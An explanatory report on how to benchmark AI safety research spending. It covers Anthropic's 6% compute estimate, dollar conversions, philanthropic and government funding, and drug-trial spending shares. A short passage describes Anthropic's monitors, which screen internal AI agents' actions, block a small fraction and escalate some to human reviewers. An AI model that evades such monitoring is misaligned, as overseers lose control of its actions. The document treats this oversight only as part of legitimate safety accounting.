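# How to Judge Whether AI Safety Research Spending Is Adequate

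## What it means to call a safety budget adequate

AI safety research is the study of how to train a model to do what its developers intend, how to notice when it does something else, and how to keep control of it. Much of this work happens inside frontier laboratories, the companies that develop the most capable AI models. It competes there with capability research, which aims to make models more able, for staff, money and compute (the processing power used to train, study and run models). People often say that safety research gets too little, or that it gets enough. Anyone who says either is comparing the spending with a standard, or benchmark. In AI, "benchmark" more often means a test of a model's ability, but it doesn't have that meaning here.

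Whether a safety budget looks adequate can depend on the benchmark. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, estimated that safety work took about 6% of its compute for AI research and development (R&D) in one week of July 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July*. That looks low next to drug development, where a company that spent 6% of its R&D money on testing would be far below the industry norm. It looks ordinary next to the share of IT budgets that many firms spend on security, which is in the same general range. Jones (2025) took a cost-benefit approach in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?* and found that in most scenarios it is worthwhile for society to spend at least 1% of GDP a year on reducing catastrophic risk from AI. For the United States that comes to about $850 per person each year,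 and the national total is far larger than any laboratory's safety budget.

### The two halves of a safety share

A safety share is safety spending divided by a stated total. People quote shares without saying what they counted as safety spending or which total they used, and both choices affect the share.

The numerator can include safety research, safety testing and safeguards. Testing checks whether a particular product is safe enough to release, while safeguards, such as misuse filters and monitoring, protect a product while it is in use. A research result may help with every later model, whereas a test mostly informs a decision about one. The cost of safeguards grows with use. A company that doubles its customers will need roughly twice as much filtering, so its safety spending will rise even if it has learned nothing new about making models safe.

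*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) proposes that AI companies publish audited accounts of their compute, and gives an example. In it, 64% of the compute goes to capability R&D, 4% to R&D with minimal effect on capability (the category that includes safety research), 4% to classifiers that check for misuse, and 19% to serving customers, while 7% sits idle. From the same accounts, a reader could calculate the safety share as 4% by counting only the research, 8% by adding the classifiers, or almost 6% by dividing the research by R&D compute alone (4 parts in 68).

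Safety spending is also hard to measure because some research improves both safety and capability. Training a model to follow instructions more reliably, for example, makes it both safer and easier to sell. Larsen and Dean count any work that improves capability as capability work, even if it also improves safety. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, lean the same way. They consider the boundaries too fuzzy for a perfect classification, and would rather count harmless work as capability work than let capability work be classified as something else. That rule suits their purpose of slowing AI development by limiting the compute that drives it, since companies would have a strong incentive to relabel their projects. But when the rule is used to judge whether a safety budget is adequate, it excludes real safety work and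 understates the share spent on safety. A company that labels its own projects for a press release has an incentive to overstate that share.

Safety spending can be measured as a share of at least five denominators. A share of R&D compute shows how a laboratory divides the processing power it has for research. R&D money also includes salaries and other research costs, and total spending adds the cost of serving customers. Revenue is what the company earns, which for a young AI company may be much less than it spends. Epoch AI, a research group, put Anthropic's total expenses for 2025 at about $9.7 billion and its revenue at $4.5 billion, so any safety budget was more than twice as large a share of revenue as of spending. GDP suits questions about what a whole society should give up.

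A hypothetical company shows how much the figures can vary. It spends $3.5 billion a year on R&D, $2.5 billion of it on compute and $1 billion on research staff. It has many safety researchers, but they use few chips, so they cost $300 million in pay and $50 million in compute.

| Denominator | Safety research counted | Safety share |
|---|---|---|
| R&D compute, $2.5 billion | $50 million | 2% |
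| Total spending, $7 billion | $350 million | 5% |
| Revenue, $5 billion | $350 million | 7% |
| R&D money, $3.5 billion | $350 million | 10% |
| Research payroll, $1 billion | $300 million | 30% |
| US GDP, about $29 trillion | $350 million | about 0.001% |

A critic can say that the company gives safety 2% and its press office can say 30%, and both are telling the truth. If the company also spends $350 million on testing and safeguards and counts that as safety spending, it can report that safety gets 10% of total spending. That figure matches the 10% of R&D money in the table but covers a different set of activities.

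The gap between compute and payroll in this example may be exaggerated, but its direction is realistic. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* offers compute allocation as one of three measures the public could use to follow AI development. Anthropic also cautioned, as the Chinese technology site IT之家 reported in *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), that safety research usually needs far less compute than training a frontier model, so its share of compute does not directly measure the total effort. The caution is fair, but Anthropic has an interest in the answer, and it remains unclear whether safety researchers would use more compute if they had it.

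### Where benchmarks come from

Once a safety share is clearly defined, someone has to choose what to compare it with. This raises what statisticians call the reference class problem. Suppose an insurer wants to estimate the chance that a 60-year-old customer who smokes and swims every morning will die within ten years. The death rate for smokers is higher than the rate for all 60-year-olds, and the rate for daily swimmers is lower. The customer belongs to all three groups. More data would make each rate more precise without showing which one to use, and narrowing the group until it matches the customer in every respect would leave only the customer, with no group death rate to use.

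Many philosophers thought the reference class problem applied only to those who define probability as a frequency. Hájek (2007), in *The reference class problem is your problem too*, argued that versions of it apply to the other main accounts of probability as well. Budgets raise much the same problem, because a spending benchmark depends on the reference class, the group of cases from which it is taken. A frontier laboratory is a software company with secrets to protect, a research organisation bringing new products to market and, if the more worried experts are right, the operator of a technology that could cause a disaster. Each description puts the laboratory in a different reference class, and each class has its own customary level of spending.

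Public debate seldom addresses this choice. *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (Huamani and Chan, 2026) quotes Nick Reese, a former US homeland security official, who suggested judging success in AI as people judge it for airlines, by punctual service and a long record without crashes. Reese may well be right that the public tolerates failures in AI that it would never accept in aviation, but his standard concerns results. We cannot tell from a long run of safe flights how much an airline or its aircraft maker had to spend to achieve it, let alone how much an AI company would have to spend.

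What other industries spend on safety is only one kind of benchmark. It is useful because it reflects real choices by companies that had to pay for them. But those companies were responding to particular laws, liabilities and pressure from customers, and what they spent cannot by itself establish what anyone ought to spend.

Experts have also proposed safety shares specifically for AI, rather than borrowing them from another industry. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) suggests a minimum share of compute for safety, with 25% as an example. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) cites two earlier figures: OpenAI's 2023 pledge of 20% of the compute it had secured by then, spread over four years, and a 2024 proposal by Bengio and colleagues to reserve at least one third of AI R&D spending for safety and ethical use. The three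 figures are not directly comparable, because each is a share of a different total and the last also covers ethical use. How much weight each proposal deserves depends on the reasoning behind its number.

The remaining kind of benchmark is a calculation of costs and benefits, such as Jones's, or Gan's model of a single laboratory's compute. A calculation makes its assumptions explicit, so a reader who rejects one can change it and see how the result changes. But the result depends entirely on those assumptions. Jones has to assume how far spending could reduce the risk, and tries values across the whole possible range, from no reduction to complete elimination.

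### Adequate for whom

A safety budget can be adequate for the company that sets it and inadequate for everyone else. Suppose a chemical firm worth $500 million has a 4% chance in the coming year of an accident that would do $5 billion of damage. The expected loss, which is the probability of a harm multiplied by its size, is $200 million. The firm's owners can lose no more than the $500 million it is worth, so their expected loss is only $20 million. Neighbours and taxpayers would bear the other $4.5 billion of damage. Economists call this an externality, meaning harm to people who don't decide how much to spend on preventing it.

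Now let the firm buy safety measures in blocks of $10 million, taking the most effective first.

| Spending | Chance of an accident | Expected saving for the owners | Expected saving for society |
|---|---|---|---|
| First $10 million | falls from 4% to 1% | $15 million | $150 million |
| Second $10 million | falls from 1% to 0.5% | $2.5 million | $25 million |
| Third $10 million | falls from 0.5% to 0.4% | $0.5 million | $5 million |

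Owners who care only about their own money stop after the first block. The second block is still worth its cost to society, but the third is not worth its cost to anyone. So the owners can defend a budget of $10 million as adequate, and their neighbours can correctly call it half of what it should be. Liability law, insurance and regulation exist partly to close this gap, but competition can widen it. A laboratory that raises its safety spending alone pays the whole cost and may fall behind its rivals, while everyone shares the benefit of lower risk. Huamani and Chan list domestic and global competition, and the pursuit of profit, among the obstacles to a coordinated slowdown.

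The table also shows the difference between the average return on safety spending and the marginal return, which is the reduction in risk bought by the next dollar or unit of compute. If the firm bought all three blocks, it would spend $30 million and save society $180 million, an average of $6 for every dollar. But the last block would return only 50 cents on the dollar, and a fourth would presumably do worse, so the high average doesn't justify spending more. Conversely, a company that already spends heavily may still have cheap, effective measures left to buy. A company's safety share therefore doesn't show what its next dollar would achieve.

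In Jones's model, people give up consumption until the last dollar they give up is worth as much to them as the reduction in risk it buys. A large risk alone therefore does not prove that spending is too low, because the spending must also reduce the risk. Jones finds scenarios in which the best budget is zero, essentially those that combine a low risk with an ineffective way of reducing it. Jones calls the baseline calculation selfish in the sense that people alive now ignore future generations. The whole population pays and benefits, so the result is a benchmark for society, and a company's shareholders could reject it without misjudging their own interests.

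A laboratory must also give something up to add a unit of safety compute, and what it gives up depends on where the compute comes from. Gan compares taking it from customers, who lose services at once, with taking it from capability research, which delays better models. Two laboratories with the same safety share could therefore have to make different sacrifices to raise it by one point.

### Four tests for a comparison

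A benchmark from another industry is only as good as the likeness behind it. Four questions probe that likeness.

1. Is the activity the same? Trials of a new drug are safety testing. Their counterpart in AI is the testing of a finished model, and a laboratory could match a drug company's spending on trials while doing no safety research.
2. Is the denominator the same? A share of an IT budget and a share of R&D compute are both percentages, but comparing them directly is like comparing one household's rent as a share of income with another's as a share of its grocery bill.
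3. Is the harm similar in size, and in who bears it? A firm that fails to protect its own trade secrets suffers much of the damage itself and has good reason to spend. An industry whose accidents mostly hurt outsiders has less reason, whatever the size of the accidents.
4. Was the comparison industry's own spending adequate? A carmaker in 1955 could match its competitors' spending on crash protection and still sell cars without seat belts as standard equipment.

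A comparison that fails a test can still be useful, and some failures are easy to repair. Anyone with a company's accounts can convert one denominator into another, and a mismatch of activities may only require counting a different part of the laboratory's budget. A difference in harm is harder to correct for. If AI could do far more damage to outsiders than the comparison industry can, that industry's share is probably too low a standard, provided that extra spending on AI safety still reduces the risk, but the comparison gives no way to calculate how much too low. Judging whether the comparison industry itself spent enough requires weighing the cost of its precautions against the harm they prevented, which cannot be done from its budgets alone, so the benchmark from industry practice then depends on a cost-benefit calculation of its own.

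## What AI safety research receives today

We need to know what AI safety research receives before we can compare it with drug trials or aircraft certification. The most detailed figure covers one week at one company. The rest of the evidence comes from financial filings, donors' announcements, government budgets, and counts of people and papers.

### One week at Anthropic

Anthropic published its estimate of about 6% on 17 September 2026, in a set of measurements of its own AI development. The estimate covers the compute the company used for AI R&D from 13 to 20 July.

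Anthropic disclosed metrics for monitoring the speed of AI development days after its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the leading developers to coordinate a slowdown. According to Wheatley (2026), in *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*, the company tracks compute partly because its allocation shows where developers are focusing. It also considers compute "among the most verifiable inputs" to AI R&D. That seems right, because an auditor can count chips and read usage logs but would struggle to check how many hours a researcher spent thinking about safety.

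The 6% figure depends on how Anthropic sorted the work. IT之家 reported that the company left out any work that advanced both safety and capability, as well as the compute that runs its misuse classifiers, because that belongs to a different part of its accounts. Anthropic calls the estimate conservative because of these exclusions.

The 6% figure for safety research's share of Anthropic's R&D compute is best read as a minimum, because it omits work that serves both safety and other purposes. If that work took 10% of the compute, counting all of it as safety research would raise the share to 16%, and if it took 30%, to 36%. The figure also omits classifiers, but a count of research should leave those out because they are safeguards. Even the minimum depends on Anthropic having sorted its own projects strictly. The company's separate caution that safety research needs little compute would apply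 even if it had classified every project perfectly.

A single week may also be unrepresentative. Suppose a laboratory uses 60 units of compute on safety research and 940 on other R&D, a safety share of 6%. The next week it starts a training run that needs another 500 units. The share falls to 4%, although safety research still uses 60 units. Large training runs start and stop, so a year of weekly figures would be far more informative than a single week's figure.

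Press accounts disagree about what a second figure in the disclosure, 12%, measures. EconoTimes reported that AI-driven R&D, meaning research led by AI systems instead of people, accounted for about 12% of Anthropic's R&D compute. IT之家 reported that safety research received about 12% of the compute used for AI-driven R&D, which would be twice safety's 6% share of R&D compute overall. The EconoTimes reading is somewhat more plausible, though not certain, because EconoTimes also reported that Anthropic discussed limiting the compute available to AI research agents, and a company considering such a limit would want to know how much those agents use now. Under either reading, the 12% is not safety's share of Anthropic's total R&D compute and can't be added to the 6%.

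Some of Anthropic's other measurements cover safety work that is hard to classify as research. In August 2026 a real-time monitor checked more than a billion decisions by AI agents working inside the company and blocked about one in 47,000. A second system reviews what agents have already done, flags about 100,000 conversation records a week for a further check, and passes roughly the 50 most urgent to human reviewers. Running these monitors is a safeguard, but studying what they catch to build a better monitor is research, and both may use the same staff and computers. Another company could easily count more or less of this work as research.

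Anthropic describes the measurements as prototypes. IT之家 noted that comparing laboratories would require a common method and independent verification. Anthropic plans to bring in evaluators from several outside organisations and give them access to systems and data comparable to that of its own risk assessment teams. For now, the 6% is a careful first-hand estimate that no outsider has verified.

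### From compute to dollars

Converting the 6% into money takes two further figures: what Anthropic spends on compute, and how much of that compute serves R&D.

There is good evidence for the first, because Anthropic filed in October 2026 to sell shares to the public and had to disclose its finances. *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that this expense was about 55% of the company's $16.286 billion revenue in the first half of the year. *Anthropic compute costs climb as Broadcom backstops a $63bn chip deal* (Dina, 2026) puts the proportion at 58% for the third quarter. Revenue that quarter reached $17 billion, according to *Anthropic's spending exposes AI's profit problem* (Rubio-Licht, 2026). Together, these figures imply a third-quarter compute bill of about $9.9 billion.

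That agrees with an estimate by Epoch AI analyst Josh You. His *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* put the third-quarter figure at nearly $10 billion, or close to $40 billion a year at the same pace. The agreement suggests the arithmetic is right, but all these figures may well come from Anthropic's own accounts, so they shouldn't count as independent measurements.

The second figure is much less certain. Compute spending pays for serving customers as well as for research, and the balance between the two can change quickly at a company whose revenue grew twelvefold in a year. Epoch AI has separated Anthropic's R&D compute from its other compute, but only for 2025, and using press reports that included the company's own projections. The table below therefore applies the 6% to three possible values for the R&D share in 2026.

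| R&D share of compute spending | Safety compute per week, at the average pace of January to June 2026 | Safety compute per week, at the average pace of July to September 2026 | Safety compute per year, at the July to September pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | $8 million | $18 million | $0.95 billion |
| 60% | $12 million | $27 million | $1.4 billion |
| 80% | $17 million | $36 million | $1.9 billion |

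Every dollar figure in the table is inferred. The week Anthropic measured came near the start of the third quarter, when spending was rising fast, so the true amount for that week probably lies between the two weekly columns. The annual column applies the 6% to the whole year, though it was measured in only one week. All the columns treat a unit of compute as costing the same whoever uses it, which would be wrong if safety teams worked mainly on older and cheaper chips. The accounts also combine compute with infrastructure, and some of the infrastructure may have little to do with research. Even if all the spending went to R&D, 6% would come to $2.4 billion a year.

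Anthropic's safety research probably uses around $1 billion to $2 billion of compute a year at the latest pace, not counting work that also improves capability. This is a very large sum by the standards of a few years ago. Josh You estimated that Anthropic spent $433 million on all its compute in 2023, less than half the lowest annual figure in the table.

However, compute spending has been growing about fourfold a year. If the safety share stays at 6% and the R&D share doesn't change, spending on safety compute will quadruple each year too. If the company instead keeps safety spending constant in dollars, the share will fall from 6% to 1.5% within a year. In that case, a critic looking at the share could say the safety budget is collapsing, while a defender looking at dollars could say it is stable.

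The gap between the two views could widen under Anthropic's plans. Rubio-Licht reported that the company expects to spend more than $895 billion in the coming years, mostly on infrastructure, and to incur about $448 billion of that before the end of 2030. The $448 billion averages roughly $105 billion a year. If Anthropic spent all of that on compute, used half the compute for R&D and gave 6% of the R&D compute to safety, safety research would receive about $3 billion of compute a year. These commitments don't oblige Anthropic to keep the share at 6%.

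It is also unclear whether a shortage of money limits safety spending now. Anthropic reported a net loss of $23.3 billion for the third quarter, which Rubio-Licht attributed largely to computing costs. But compute cost about $9.9 billion and revenue was $17 billion, so most of the loss must have come from something else. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) traces an earlier loss of about $80 billion to the company's rising value, which forced it to revalue notes that were due to convert into shares. Such a revaluation uses no cash, and it probably explains the third-quarter loss too. By Mowshowitz's reading, Anthropic had a positive cash flow of $3.9 billion in the first half of 2026 and $131 billion on hand. Anyone who argues that the company can't do more safety research would need a better reason than its net loss, such as a shortage of chips or the harm of falling behind competitors.

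Mowshowitz also thought that the filing played down how far Anthropic would go in accepting real costs for safety. A share offering has to appeal to investors, so the wording may reflect its audience more than the company's safety budget. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation. According to its *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), it must balance its stockholders' financial interests against the interests of people whom its conduct materially affects and against its stated public purpose, the responsible development of advanced AI. This gives directors some freedom to spend more on safety than would maximise profit, but it doesn't set a minimum for that spending.

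The dollar figures also exclude pay. Epoch AI could not separate Anthropic's staff costs from its other expenses, so including safety researchers' salaries would require another assumption. Counting pay would probably raise the safety share above 6%, because safety researchers seem to use relatively little compute.

### What the other developers disclose

Outsiders know far more about how much compute large AI developers use than about how much of it goes to safety research. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) describes estimates of compute use for OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta Superintelligence Labs (Meta's frontier AI unit) and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI). The estimates cover both AI R&D and inference (running finished models). An outsider would need the companies' internal records to divide the R&D compute between safety and capability.

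OpenAI's total compute spending is the easiest to put in dollars. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI's president testified that the company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, three times as much as in 2025. One percent of that is $500 million, so modest uncertainty about the share spent on safety leaves safety spending uncertain by billions of dollars. OpenAI's 2023 pledge of 20% is not a reliable estimate of the share it spends on safety now.

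Google DeepMind and Meta's laboratory raise a different difficulty, because each belongs to a parent company that owns an enormous number of chips, and Epoch AI pointed out that only part of that capacity goes to the frontier laboratory. Even an exact figure for Google DeepMind's safety spending would be hard to interpret without a matching total for the laboratory, since Google's accounts also cover search, advertising and cloud services. SpaceXAI, a division of SpaceX, poses the same problem. Accounting methods also differ. OpenAI and Anthropic rent almost all their hardware, so their spending on compute appears mainly as a running cost. A parent company that buys its chips spreads the cost over several years as the equipment loses value, so two laboratories could report different costs for doing the same work on the same chips.

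Epoch AI found enough data to break down spending at two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, into R&D compute, other compute, staff and everything else. Because it could separate staff costs as well as R&D compute, outsiders can in this respect see more of their finances than of Anthropic's. But the breakdown doesn't show safety spending, since safety researchers' pay would be counted under staff and their experiments under R&D compute. DeepSeek and Alibaba, two of China's best-known developers, are not in the breakdown.

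Many developers publish safety policies and the results of tests on new models. These can show whether a company ran a particular test, but not what the test cost or how much research went into it. As recently as November 2026, Lifland (2026) proposed regular, audited reports that separate safety R&D from other uses of compute, in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*. The proposal implies that companies were not already publishing such reports.

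### Donors and governments

Outside the laboratories, most funding for safety research comes from philanthropy and governments. Their figures are easier to find than the laboratories' figures, but are often for an offer, a promise or an institution's entire budget rather than a year's spending on research.

Coefficient Giving (called Open Philanthropy until November 2025) has long been the field's largest philanthropic funder. In early 2025 it offered $40 million for technical safety research in one call for proposals, and it also makes grants outside such calls. By the estimates above, $40 million would pay for one to five weeks of Anthropic's safety compute. The comparison is a little unfair, since research grants pay mainly for people, but it gives a sense of how far laboratory spending has outgrown ordinary grants.

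Longview Philanthropy advises wealthy donors and runs its own funds. Its contribution is harder to isolate because a donor and an adviser can both truthfully report the same gift, one as money given and the other as money directed.

The OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI, has made much larger promises. In October 2025 it committed $25 billion to health and what it calls AI resilience, with no deadline for spending it. In March 2026 it said it expected to invest at least $1 billion over the following year across medical research, jobs and the economy, community programmes and AI resilience. AI resilience covers more than research on making models safe. Depending on how the foundation divides the money, it could become one of the largest funders of safety research or remain a minor one.

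Government budgets are smaller. The UK AI Security Institute, which tests frontier models and studies their risks, had an annual budget of about £66 million in 2025. In the United States, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) does similar testing within the national standards agency, and Congress provided up to $10 million for it in the 2026 fiscal year. The European Union's AI Office, which has to enforce the AI Act as well as understand the technology, sought outside technical help on AI safety in 2025 through a contract worth about €9 million.

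Most of this money pays for work other than safety research in the narrow sense, such as testing new models for dangerous abilities or enforcing laws. Developing better tests does require research, and the British institute does a good deal of it, but counting its whole budget would overstate research spending. Counting only specialised institutes, however, would miss the public grants that pay for safety research in universities.

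The British institute also runs the Alignment Project, a fund for research on making AI systems behave as people intend. It began in July 2025 with £15 million and had grown to £27 million by February 2026, including £5.6 million from OpenAI. Someone adding up safety funding could count OpenAI's contribution three times, because OpenAI can report it as safety spending, the fund as part of its £27 million, and a university that wins a grant as research income.

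### Why published totals differ

This problem seriously affects the largest total in circulation, $2.879 billion. That figure comes from a map of the AI safety movement's funding published by Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a communication researcher and prominent critic of the movement. The map combines past grants, transfers between organisations and projections of future giving.

Adding such items together can overstate annual research spending. In a hypothetical example, a donor gives $100 million to a grant-making fund in 2024. The fund passes $80 million of it to research institutes in 2025 and announces plans to give another $200 million by 2028. A map that includes all three items shows $380 million. Yet the institutes have received only $80 million, and if they spend it over two years, research spending averages $40 million a year.

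A map of this kind can still help someone learn how much wealth backs a movement, or which organisations depend on the same donor. For those purposes, it makes sense to include earlier gifts and future promises. Transfers show who funds whom, though nobody should add them to the total. But comparing $2.879 billion with one year of spending by AI companies makes safety research look much better funded than it is.

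Totals can also be too small, because lists of grants leave out what laboratories spend internally. By the estimates above, Anthropic's safety compute alone is probably worth more in a year than all the government budgets just described. Someone who counts only philanthropy will find hundreds of millions of dollars at most and may conclude that the field is tiny. Including the laboratories could multiply the total several times, but most of the added amount would be a guess, because only Anthropic's share is known and its dollar value depends on an assumption.

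Lists also differ over what belongs to the field. Some include AI policy work, training programmes for new researchers, and campaigns for regulation. These activities may reduce risk, a few perhaps more cheaply than research does, but they should be counted separately from experiments on how to make a model safe.

### People and papers

Counting people avoids some of these problems, since a researcher whose salary passes through three organisations is counted only once. Stephen McAleese's *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* estimated that the equivalent of about 1,100 people worked full-time on AI safety. About 600 did technical work and 500 did other work, such as policy and governance. McAleese's comparable estimate for 2022 was about 400, of whom 300 did technical work.

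The count covers organisations that identify themselves with AI safety, so it leaves out many university researchers who work on closely related problems, such as making models reliable or understanding how they work internally. It also depends on estimates of how many people do safety work inside the large laboratories, where job titles are a poor guide to who does it. The count is for 2025, when the field was already growing fast.

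On the rough assumption that each of the 600 technical workers cost between $300,000 and $1 million a year, including overheads, their total cost was between $180 million and $600 million a year. Even the top of that range is below the lowest annual estimate for Anthropic's safety compute in 2026. The comparison is loose because the years differ and both figures rest on assumptions, but it suggests that compute has become a major cost of safety research, even if training frontier models uses far more of it.

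Estimates of safety's share of publications are even older and rougher. The Emerging Technology Observatory, a project at Georgetown University, estimated that about 2% of AI research articles published between 2017 and 2022 concerned safety. It used software to sort the articles by subject, and a different definition of "safety" would change the estimate. Most of that period came before ChatGPT's release in November 2022, after which both AI research and concern about AI's risks grew quickly.

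A count of papers gives equal weight to a short workshop paper and a project that took a large team two years. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, found 80 safety papers by Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI from January 2022 to July 2024, or about one paper per company per month. This count also omits unpublished research, and companies may have commercial or security reasons to keep some of their most useful safety results private.

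Most of these figures measure something other than a year's spending on safety research, as the table shows.

| Figure | Year | What it counts | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 6% of AI R&D compute | One week in July 2026 | Anthropic's safety research, without work that also advances capability | Fair: first-hand, but the company classified its own work and nobody has verified it |
| Nearly $10 billion | July to September 2026 | All of Anthropic's compute and infrastructure | High: consistent with the company's filings |
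| About $1 billion to $2 billion a year | Pace of July to September 2026 | Anthropic's safety compute, excluding pay | Low: assumes an R&D share and extends one week to a year |
| $50 billion | 2026 | All of OpenAI's compute, with no separate figure for safety | Fair: testimony by the company's president, but partly a forecast |
| $40 million | 2025 | One Coefficient Giving call for technical research proposals | High as an offer, but only part of its giving |
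| At least $1 billion | Year from March 2026 | Planned OpenAI Foundation spending on all causes | Low as a guide to safety research |
| £66 million a year | 2025 | The whole UK AI Security Institute | High for the budget, lower for research alone |
| Up to $10 million | Fiscal year 2026 | CAISI, mainly testing and standards | High as a ceiling |
| About €9 million | 2025 | One EU contract for technical help on AI safety | High for the contract, but not an annual budget |
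| $2.879 billion | Several years, past and future | Weiss-Blatt's map of grants, transfers and projections | Low as a measure of annual research spending |
| About 1,100 full-time equivalents | 2025 | Technical and other staff at organisations that identify with AI safety | Fair: leaves out many university researchers |
| About 2% of AI articles | 2017 to 2022 | Articles that software classified as concerning safety | Fair for its period, but out of date |

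## Drug development: the share of R&D spent on testing

Drug companies spend more of their R&D money on clinical trials, which test drugs on people, than on any other stage of development. Someone who thinks an AI laboratory should be at least as careful as a drug company might therefore expect the laboratory to spend a large part of its budget on safety. A benchmark would require knowing what drug companies spend on safety, but nobody publishes that figure. Companies report their spending by stage, and at most stages researchers study whether the drug harms people together with whether it works.

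### From the laboratory to the patient

As Sertkaya and Berger describe in *Drug Development* (2024), a report for the US health department, researchers first look for a compound that acts on some part of a disease process. They then refine it and check what else in the body it acts on, since hitting the wrong target may cause side effects.

Next comes preclinical testing in cells and animals. It includes toxicology tests, which give researchers an idea of which organs the drug might damage and at what dose. The tests also show whether the drug has the intended effect in animals, though many drugs that work in animals fail in people. Before testing the drug in people, the company must send the animal data and its trial plans to the US regulator, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which has 30 days to object.

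Phase I trials mainly test safety. Researchers give different doses of the drug to between 20 and 100 people, usually healthy volunteers, and monitor them closely. Because healthy volunteers don't have the disease, testing the drug on them can't show whether it works as a cure. When researchers expect a drug to be highly toxic, they give it to people with the disease instead, according to the Congressional Budget Office's *Research and Development in the Pharmaceutical Industry*.

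Phase II trials enrol several hundred patients. They give early evidence of whether the drug works in people and a better idea of the right dose and the common side effects.

Phase III trials enroll 300 to 3,000 patients, and sometimes more. Researchers usually assign patients at random to the new drug or a comparison treatment, and neither the patients nor their doctors know who is getting which. The results show how well the drug works and reveal side effects too uncommon to appear in smaller trials.

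The number of patients a Phase III trial needs depends on the size of the drug's benefit. Suppose 10% of people with some disease die within a year. If a drug cuts that rate to 5%, researchers need about 430 patients in each of two groups to have an 80% chance of detecting the benefit at the usual level of statistical significance. If the drug cuts the rate only to 7.5%, they need about 2,000 in each. The second drug's trial will cost several times as much, even if the drug is no more dangerous than the first.

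If the trials go well, the company applies to the FDA for approval. It must show that the drug is safe and effective and that it can manufacture the drug properly, and the FDA inspects the factory. No drug is perfectly safe, so regulators weigh each drug's risks against its benefits, and they accept side effects in a cancer drug that they would not accept in a cold remedy.

Monitoring continues after approval because even a large trial can miss rare side effects. If a drug seriously harms one patient in 10,000, a trial in which 3,000 people take it has about a 74% chance of including no cases. If ten million people take the drug, about 1,000 will be seriously harmed. Phase IV studies look for such effects and measure how well the drug works over longer periods.

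In one sample that the Congressional Budget Office cites, about 60 of every 100 drugs that entered Phase I went on to Phase II, just over 20 reached Phase III, and about 12 won approval. Some of the rest failed in trials, and companies dropped others to concentrate on more promising drugs.

### What companies spend at each stage

The most useful breakdown comes from an annual survey by PhRMA, a US trade association of mostly large drug companies. PhRMA (2022) reported that its members spent $102.3 billion on R&D in 2021. EFPIA, the industry's European association, published newer results, for 2024, in *The Pharmaceutical Industry in Figures* (2026).

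| Stage | 2021, all R&D | 2024, all R&D | 2021, categorised R&D only | 2024, categorised R&D only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preclinical | 14.7% | 15.0% | 18% | 21% |
| Phase I | 9.0% | 7.0% | 11% | 10% |
| Phase II | 11.5% | 10.2% | 14% | 15% |
| Phase III | 28.7% | 27.4% | 35% | 39% |
| Approval | 4.9% | 2.7% | 6% | 4% |
| Phase IV | 12.9% | 7.7% | 16% | 11% |
| Uncategorised | 18.2% | 30.0% | | |

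Phases I to III rose from 60% to 64% of the R&D spending that companies categorised. The first two columns show a fall from 49% to 45% because they give shares of all R&D spending, and companies left far more of it uncategorised in 2024.

Most of the shift happened between 2022 and 2023. Uncategorised spending rose from 20.0% of the total to 30.1%, according to the 2024 and 2025 editions of EFPIA's *The Pharmaceutical Industry in Figures*, while the share for Phases I to III fell from 48.4% to 43.8%. Drug development takes a decade or more, so a change this sudden probably reflects how companies filled in the survey more than how they tested drugs.

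PhRMA's survey divides R&D spending by stage of development, so its categories are only a rough guide to what the money was for. "Preclinical" covers everything from the first synthesis of a compound to the first test in people, which includes much more than toxicology. "Phase IV" covers any R&D on a drug already on sale. The survey leaves out routine quality control, which protects patients from bad batches but doesn't count as R&D.

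The Congressional Budget Office sorts the industry's R&D by purpose instead. Companies invent new drugs and develop them, which includes running trials, applying for approval and designing production processes. They also work on new doses and uses for existing drugs, run trials to show that their drug beats a rival's, and monitor the safety of drugs on the market. Only this monitoring is purely about safety. A trial against a rival's drug may be largely marketing, but if the company's drug is already on sale, the trial's cost is counted under Phase IV, along with the search for rare side effects. The office doesn't say how much money goes to each purpose.

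PhRMA's members may not be typical of the industry. They account for roughly 75% to 85% of its R&D spending, but smaller companies do much of the early work and often sell the resulting drugs to larger ones. A large company that buys a drug just before Phase III will report heavy spending on trials and very little on discovery, so testing will make up a larger share of its reported R&D spending than it would for a company that did all the work itself.

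### A narrow safety share and a broad one

A narrow definition of safety spending would count toxicology, Phase I and safety monitoring. The survey reports only Phase I separately, at 7.0% of R&D in 2024. Toxicology is part of the 15.0% spent on preclinical work, and safety monitoring is part of the 7.7% spent on Phase IV. So the narrow share is between 7.0% and 29.7%. If half of preclinical and half of Phase IV spending concerned safety, the share would be about 18%, but that split is a guess.

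A broad definition would count all trials in people, from Phase I to Phase IV. That comes to 52.3%.

| What counts as safety spending | Share of all R&D, 2024 | Share of categorised R&D, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Phase I only | 7% | 10% |
| Narrow share, with half of preclinical work and half of Phase IV | 18% | 26% |
| Narrow share at its upper limit, with all of both | 30% | 42% |
| Broad share, with all human trials | 52% | 75% |

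A critic of AI companies could therefore say that the drug industry spends half or even three quarters of its R&D money on making sure its products are safe, while a defender could say it spends 7%. The broad share is fairly stable when measured against categorised spending only, where it was 76% in 2021. Measured against all R&D, it seems to fall by ten points because of the uncategorised spending.

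Better accounts would narrow this range but could not produce a single correct figure, because one trial often tests both safety and effectiveness. For example, a Phase III trial might cost $100 million, when a trial that measured only whether the drug works would cost $90 million and one that measured only side effects would cost $70 million. We could legitimately count safety spending as $10 million, the amount it adds to a trial the company would run anyway, or as $70 million, the cost of getting the safety evidence by itself.

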